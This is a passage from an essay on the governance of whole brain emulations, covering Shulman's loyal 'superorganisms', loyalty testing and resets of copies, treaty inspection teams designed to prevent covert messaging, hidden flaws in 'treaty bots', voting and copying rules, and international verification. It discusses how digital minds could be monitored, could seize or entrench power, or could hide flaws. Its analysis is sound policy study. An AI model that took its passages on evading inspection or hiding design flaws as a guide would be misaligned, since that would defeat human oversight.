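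Members could be loyal for various reasons. Some might think they survive as long as a similar copy does. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers thought a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Others might expect to die but, like soldiers, be willing to, if another copy took over their projects. Even someone who cared only about her own descendants would have a reason to encourage loyalty. If she is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, she will want each of them to care equally about both too.

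Shulman describes how a group could produce workers it trusted. It would save an emulation when her loyalties seemed right, then put copies of her through psychological tests and staged temptations while observers examined the emulation software directly. If the copies passed, the group would put more copies from the same saved state to work. Experience might change their views, so each copy would agree to end after a short period and be replaced by a new copy from the tested state.

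Governments could use this method to staff an entire army, police force and civil service, perhaps with one such official for every other resident. Shulman stresses that the same force could uphold a liberal constitution, prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, or maintain a permanent totalitarian state. Rulers today depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A ruler with a uniform force could test a few copies to find out in advance which orders the rest would obey.

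Competition between countries could spread the practice. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country with a major advantage in productivity or growth could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power, so other countries might drop their own restrictions to keep up. Superorganisms might also take greater risks in war. Shulman imagines a power that can destroy another by striking first, but will lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could regard it as a temporary loss of hardware and rebuild its numbers from saved files, using what it had captured.

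Copying loyal workers could also make peace easier to enforce. Shulman proposes that two countries that distrust each other could use joint inspection teams to enforce an agreement not to develop a dangerous technology. Each government would supply copies it had tested for loyalty. The team would run inside a program whose code both sides could read, and all its members would see the same information. Any member could alert the world to a violation through an independent channel. Messages would have to be short and public, to make secret codes difficult. After each inspection, the team would be reset to a state saved beforehand, so neither country would learn the other's military secrets.

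More countries could join in the same way until the inspectors covered the whole world. This would create a singleton, the single authority Bostrom thought could restrain competition. Shulman thinks emulations would have good reason to build one, because unrestrained competition could force them to accept dangerous changes to their minds. He concludes that superorganisms reduce the danger of endless competition but increase the danger of a world government with terrible values.

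Bostrom and Shulman warn that if countries use digital minds to enforce agreements ("treaty bots"), one country might hide a flaw in the design that the other could not detect. They suggest that the less skilled side could build the enforcer, if it is able to, and the more skilled side could inspect it. They also note that an attacker could experiment on exact copies until it found a psychological weakness, then use it against the whole clan, which means an army of identical soldiers could fail all at once.

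### What would shared values cost?

Hanson responded in *Shulman On Superorgs* that Shulman underestimates how hard it is to keep values the same. Organisms and firms often achieve strong loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a team more closely than a nation. Parts of a large system have to adapt to local conditions, and their values may change as they do. Finding and correcting these changes could take a lot of resources.

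Replacing workers with fresh copies would prevent the changes but also discard what the workers had learned. Copies in different jobs would each discover something useful, and there may be no way to merge their minds into one that knows it all. The emulation with the best average performance across many jobs could also be much worse at each job than the specialist. Hanson also argues that evolution has already adapted people to loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

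Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits of group devotion more cheaply. A copy could agree before it existed that it would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. It would have to accept these terms peacefully, but it would not have to be devoted to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights between copies of one person would add little to the cost. Hanson concedes that workers with identical training would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, so organisations might become somewhat larger.

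The time lost to retraining is a strong argument against the idea that superorganisms would take over the whole economy. Suppose an employer replaced its workers after every 1,000 hours, and each new copy spent its first 50 hours learning what had changed. The employer would lose 5 per cent of its workers' time, more than the best clan's 3 per cent lead over the runner-up. A firm in a competitive market could not sustain this loss unless loyalty saved it at least as much.

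A government could pay more for loyal workers because it does not have to sell policing at the lowest price. A ruler who feared a coup might gladly pay 5 per cent more for a reliable army. Hanson's points about innovation also matter less for guards and inspectors than for firms. Shulman's treaty system does not require countries to share values, since each country's inspectors would be loyal only to that country. Hanson's reply therefore leaves open the possibility of control by states, which would need to agree on little more than what the inspectors should look for.

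Bostrom and Shulman propose that several parts of society jointly control any automated army or police force, to prevent coups. They also suggest that penalties might have to target a group's aims or the people who created it, since punishing individual members would not deter those willing to die.

### One copy, one vote

Elections could give people some control over such a state, but giving every copy an equal vote would let the largest clans decide the outcome. A trillion emulations would cast 99 per cent of the votes in a world with 10 billion humans. A clan with 16 per cent of those emulations would have 16 times as many votes as all humans combined. The winners could change the laws on property and welfare.

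A candidate might not need a large clan before an election. In a country with 100 million voters, a candidate could outvote everyone else by running slightly more than 100 million copies of a supporter for an hour on election day. At $1 per copy, this would cost about $100 million. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a democracy has to change its voting rules or regulate the creation of such minds.

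Commenters in *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong forum discussion, suggested, among other changes, making new copies wait before they could vote, so that they had time to form their own opinions. Children already wait 18 years. But if the law counted calendar years, a clan could run its new copies at a thousandth of human speed and pay only about $158 for each one's wait. If the law counted years of experience, the wait would cost about $158,000 at any speed, but a copy running a thousand times faster than a human could finish it in less than a week. A commenter added that copies might not develop different opinions anyway, since people who wanted political power would choose to copy minds that kept their opinions.

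Another suggestion was to divide a person's vote between her and her copies. Total voting power would stay the same, so copying would not change an election's result unless someone changed her mind. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that creators might share their voting power with their copies. They argue that we would probably demand a rule like this if humans could duplicate themselves, so applying it to emulations need not be discrimination.

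If a trillion workers were copied from only 300 people, the rule would give them 300 votes in total, against 10 billion for the humans. The workers would have almost no say in the laws that governed them, however much their experiences had diverged. The rule would prevent a clan from buying an election, but it would also make it easier for human owners to keep their workers in slavery.

Hughes tentatively suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. If each original counted as one personality and each running copy as one body, humans would dominate the first chamber and emulations the second. Each group could then block laws that harmed it. Neither could easily change existing laws, so each group's position would depend heavily on who had written them.

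Differences in speed would also complicate voting. An emulation running at ten times human speed would experience a four-year term of government as 40 years, and one commenter asked whether it should have ten votes. Another replied that this would give more power to the rich, because speed costs money.

A secret ballot would also protect copies less than it protects people now. An employer who wanted to know how Ada's clan had voted could ask a few copies in private, or run a saved copy through a mock election. The employer could then reward or punish the whole clan without knowing how any particular copy had voted.

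Shulman and Bostrom think that humans and digital minds could both do very well if they agreed in advance on how to divide resources. In their example, digital minds that can benefit greatly from resources get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent. Even that share could make humans extremely rich, because digital minds might create so much wealth. The difficulty would be keeping the majority from taking the humans' share later. Shulman and Bostrom consider creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold the agreement, but ask whether it is acceptable to design someone's preferences to guarantee consent. Employers of emulations would not have to design this preference, because they could look for people who already had it.

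## Could the originals be chosen on purpose?

A government, company or research project might want originals whom employers would pass over, and could try to choose them before the market did. Shulman suggests something like this at the end of his paper on superorganisms. He fears that competition will give emulations values most people today would find inhuman before there is a world authority able to restrain competition. So he would try to shape the first emulations "in benevolent directions, through careful selection, testing, and cultivation". Their copies could then form the groups that enforce treaties. Shulman gives the idea only two sentences and does not say who should choose the originals.

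### Uploading trusted researchers first

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence would choose to upload alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. These researchers may not finish their work before the systems become dangerous. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a talk by a researcher known as davidad, who thinks unlimited funding might produce human uploads before 2040. Someone could then run uploaded alignment researchers at high speed, instead of slowing AI down or trying to make the same researchers more productive.

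*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) argues that this would come too late and cost too much. It estimates that one emulation would use about 20,000 of the chips now used for AI, cost $40,000 an hour and run at most about five times faster than a person. Scanning a brain would cost at least $1 billion. AI that does the same work more cheaply would probably come first, so the uploaded researchers would matter only if countries had halted AI development. The paper gives about a 1 per cent chance that emulations would be useful and that countries would agree on such a halt. These costs are for the first emulations, and Ada's $1 an hour assumes that the hourly cost has fallen by a factor of 40,000.

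Character is harder to select for than ability. *3. Uploading* argues that even the best people are too self-interested to hold superhuman power, since not even very good parents are completely selfless. This is a strong objection to giving a few copies control of everything, but a weaker one to employing them as researchers whom others can overrule.

A more practical difficulty is that the scan kills the candidate, so the project has to choose her from her record as a biological person and can run Shulman's tests only afterwards, on her copies. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* warns that small errors in modelling how neurons change over time could affect a copy like long-term drug use, leaving her recognisable but with a different personality. The copy of a trustworthy person might therefore not be trustworthy.

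### Ability, trust and fair representation

The aims conflict when a project can run only a few emulations. Suppose it can run three and has six candidates from three regions, each with a third of the world's people. In the table, a median researcher's output is 1.

| Candidate | Research output | Chance of abusing power | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edith | 4.0 | 10% | North |
| Farid | 3.8 | 8% | North |
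| Grace | 3.6 | 6% | East |
| Ivo | 2.5 | 1% | East |
| Kemi | 2.4 | 1% | East |
| Jun | 2.0 | 4% | South |

Edith, Farid and Grace produce the most, 11.4 in total, but none of them represents the South. If their risks are independent, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one of them abuses their power. Ivo, Kemi and Jun are the safest team, with a risk of 6 per cent, but they produce only 6.9 and none of them represents the North. Any team with one member from each region has to include Jun. The most productive such team produces 9.6 with a risk of 19 per cent, and the safest produces 8.3 with a risk of 13 per cent.

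The project could also fill all three places with copies of one person. Three copies of Edith would produce 12.0. If they shared her loyalties completely, either all of them would abuse their power or none would, so the risk would be 10 per cent. Three copies of Ivo would produce 7.5 with a risk of 1 per cent. Each set of copies is more productive and safer than the mixed team chosen for the same aim. A project that selected only for ability and trust might therefore use even fewer originals than the market would.

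This changes if every important decision needs two of the three to agree, so that no one can do serious harm alone. The chance that at least two of Edith, Farid and Grace are untrustworthy is 1.8 per cent, while for three copies of Edith it is still 10 per cent. The mixed team is then nearly as safe as three copies of Ivo and produces 50 per cent more.

A fair sample of humanity would need many more people. By the memo's estimate, 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2026 could run about 20 emulations. If the project chose 20 people at random, it would have an 82 per cent chance of leaving out a given view held by 1 per cent of people. It would also lose most of the output it could get by copying the best person in the world, who produces at least four times as much as the median person. The project could instead let able emulations do the research and let biological people from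 every region decide how to use it. The memo makes a similar point about oversight, arguing that there is little reason to add expensive emulations when biological humans are available.

### Rules on copying

A state could also leave hiring to employers but change the rules they hire under. Employers would still copy whoever did each unit of work most cheaply, so to affect who gets copied, a rule would have to change what workers cost, which workers are available, or how many copies of each are allowed.

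A cap on copies per original would spread the work across more clans but raise prices. With a cap of 10,000, a trade with a million jobs needs a hundred clans. Hanson's order statistics imply that the hundredth-best clan produces about 17 per cent less per hour than the best, so customers would pay about a fifth more. Clans could evade a cap on numbers by running faster. At a thousand times human speed, 10,000 copies do the work of ten million people, so the law would have to limit hours of experience instead.

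Hanson and Hughes (2006) disagree about whether there is a moral objection to limits on copying. Hanson thinks it is good to create lives worth living, so preventing vast numbers of them counts against a limit, though not decisively. Hughes replies that only people who already exist have rights.

A state could use licences to approve each original before anyone copied her. If it approved a thousand people without regard to ability, the best of them at a given job would produce about half as much as the best person in the world. A firm could then double its output per worker by copying the world's best without a licence. Choosing the thousand for their skill would reduce the temptation to do this, but officials would then choose much the same people as employers would.

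A licence would be easiest to enforce at the scanning stage. The 2026 memo estimates that scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and up to 4,000 workers, and Schons counts only a few hundred researchers in the field worldwide. Once the scan is saved as a file, smugglers could send it over a network or register it as a copy of someone who has a licence.

The effect of a tax on copies depends on its form. Suppose Dora drafts 3 per cent more contracts an hour than Ada but insists on $1.25 an hour, and so loses the work to Ada, who charges $1.20. A flat tax of $1 per running hour raises the cost of the contracts Ada drafts in an hour to $2.20, while Dora can draft the same number for $2.18, so Dora's clan takes over. The tax favours ability over low pay demands, but one clan still does all the work.

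A tax on each copy that rises with the size of her clan would spread the work among more clans. Suppose there are 100 million emulated contract lawyers, all candidates are as undemanding as Ada, and the hourly tax on each copy is one cent for every million copies in her clan. With the gaps in ability that Hanson estimates, more than 20 clans would share the trade, and a contract would cost about $1.36. A large clan could avoid the tax by registering its branches as different people, so tax officials would have to compare the files.

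Minimum pay makes employers choose by output alone, but it also creates a large reward for cheating. In Hanson's example from the debate, hardware costs $1 a year and the law requires pay of $100 a year. John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers, who would cost him $1 million a year if he hired them legally. If he instead ran 10,000 copies of himself without paying them, they would cost $10,000 a year plus the cost of hiding the computers, and they would be unlikely to report him. Hanson doubts that regulation could raise pay to more than ten times its unregulated level.

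Hughes answers that technology can make enforcement cheaper. For example, he breaks the speed limit every day and has had two tickets in ten years, but a tracker in every car could catch every speeder. He would also require uploads to spend at least 30 per cent of their computing time on themselves. This would raise the cost of an upload who would otherwise work without a break by about 43 per cent and add nothing for one who already insisted on that much leisure, so being willing to work all the time would no longer help anyone get copied.

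A right to refuse copying protects people who don't want copies, but it would do little for wages as long as others were willing. Employers could also evade it by asking repeatedly. Suppose a worker would agree only one time in a hundred, depending on her mood and how the employer put the question. The employer could restore her saved state after each refusal and ask again, with a 95 per cent chance of her agreeing within 300 attempts. To prevent this, the law could make one refusal binding on every copy started from the same saved state.

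Publicly funded scans would remove most of the cost that protects established clans from slightly better newcomers, so more small trades could have their own specialists. But being scanned would not guarantee work, and most of the scans might stay in storage unless the state also paid for computing time. Officials could choose their friends, though a lottery among qualified applicants would make this harder.

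### Bans and delay

In 1994, Hanson advised politicians to tax uploads and copies rather than forbid them, and to give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would still grow faster than without uploads. A tax of one cent per running hour would add less than 1 per cent to Ada's costs, but if a trillion workers ran around the clock at human speed, it would raise about $8,760 a year for each of 10 billion humans. Hanson also warned against especially heavy taxes, because groups that live apart from the rest of society are more likely to rebel.

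He argues that delay would lengthen the first uploads' lead in experience, because computers would be cheaper. He adds that other supporting technologies would be more mature, which could make the change more sudden and increase the risk of military and social instability. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) also conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that sooner is probably safer, because slower processors would make the technology's impact more gradual.

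But delay might also make scanning cheaper, so more people could join at the start. In *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) expected companies to create most of the first uploads well before ordinary people could afford to upload themselves. He conceded that access would be fairer if the price fell overnight from $100 billion for a destructive scan to $1,000 for a non-destructive one, but he thought such a sudden drop was unrealistic.

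We can test his argument with a calculation. The first uploads' lead in experience is the time before others can be scanned, multiplied by the speed at which the uploads run. Suppose that without any delay this gap would be five years and the uploads would run at ten times human speed, giving them a lead of 50 years. If the price of computing halves every two years, a ten-year delay would let them run 32 times faster for the same money. The lead would then shrink only if the delay also cut the gap to less than about eight weeks, so on these numbers Hanson is probably right.

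The argument is weaker if emulations have to retire after about a century of experience, as Hanson expects. A lead of 1,600 years would then be worth little more than a lead of 100, so the delay would roughly double the useful lead instead of multiplying it by 32. Retirement would not limit the early clans' lead in wealth.

The effect also depends on what governments forbid. If they banned running emulations but allowed people to store scans, millions of originals might be ready when the ban ended, and none would have a head start. Most would be people who had died in the meantime, since scanning destroys the brain. A ban on scanning would have the opposite effect, because computers would improve while nobody was being scanned. Eckersley and Sandberg suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start.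 They are less confident of this than of their conclusion about timing.

### One permissive country

If an emulation economy can double every few weeks, as Hanson expects, one country could undermine all these rules by refusing to adopt them. Suppose a country with 1 per cent of world output allows unlimited copying and doubles its output every four weeks, while the others ban copying and hardly grow. Its output would exceed theirs combined in about six months. The others could refuse to sell it chips, fuel or raw materials, but they would have to act early and together.

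Milder rules would be easier to keep, and a small tax might survive competition between countries where a ban would not. Suppose two countries start out equal, only one has rules, and the other doubles its output every four weeks. If the rules cut the first country's growth rate by 1 per cent, its rival would be about 20 per cent larger after two years, which is roughly as long as Hanson expects the era to last. If they cut it by 10 per cent, the rival would be six times as large, and if they halved it, about 8,000 times.

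A rival might go further and stop using ordinary human minds. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* asks who would win if one company or government used only human uploads and another gave up all human compatibility to maximise intelligence. The plan to upload alignment researchers is also vulnerable to rivals, because it requires everyone else to stop improving AI. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the first human emulation will probably take a year or more to build, even with the help of very advanced AI. If an agreement to halt AI development had a one in twelve chance of collapsing each month, its chance of lasting a year would be about 35 per cent.

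### What an agreement would have to verify

Hanson and Hughes agree that wage rules would work only with global governance, because any "free wage zone" would attract the work. Inspectors would need to know whom each country had scanned, how many hours each person's copies had run, and whether engineers had altered the copies. Copies of one person begin with the same neural wiring, so comparing their files should reveal most false identities.

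Undeclared copies would be harder to find. Hanson mentions that inspectors could check every computer able to run an upload at reasonable efficiency, or estimate how many workers a product requires and look for firms that report too few. The second method might catch John Smith, who would report no employees, but it would probably miss a firm that hid a twentieth of its workforce.

Inspection would be easiest at the beginning, when each emulation would need 20,000 chips. A hidden team of 100 would need two million, or 5 per cent of the 40 million chips forecast in the 2026 memo for the whole world by the end of the year. Once an emulation costs $1 an hour to run, the same team could be hidden in far more places. If computers kept improving during a delay, cheating would become easier, which strengthens Hanson's case against delaying.

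The agreement would also depend on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing power, but likely to destabilise world politics if thieves can easily take it. They tentatively favour open research and free software because openness would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, but they warn that it may be more dangerous if computers are deeply insecure. But security that keeps out thieves can also keep out inspectors, so countries would have to give inspectors a form of access that nobody could use to steal emulations. Shulman's joint inspection teams, with their short public messages and regular resets, could help to solve this problem.
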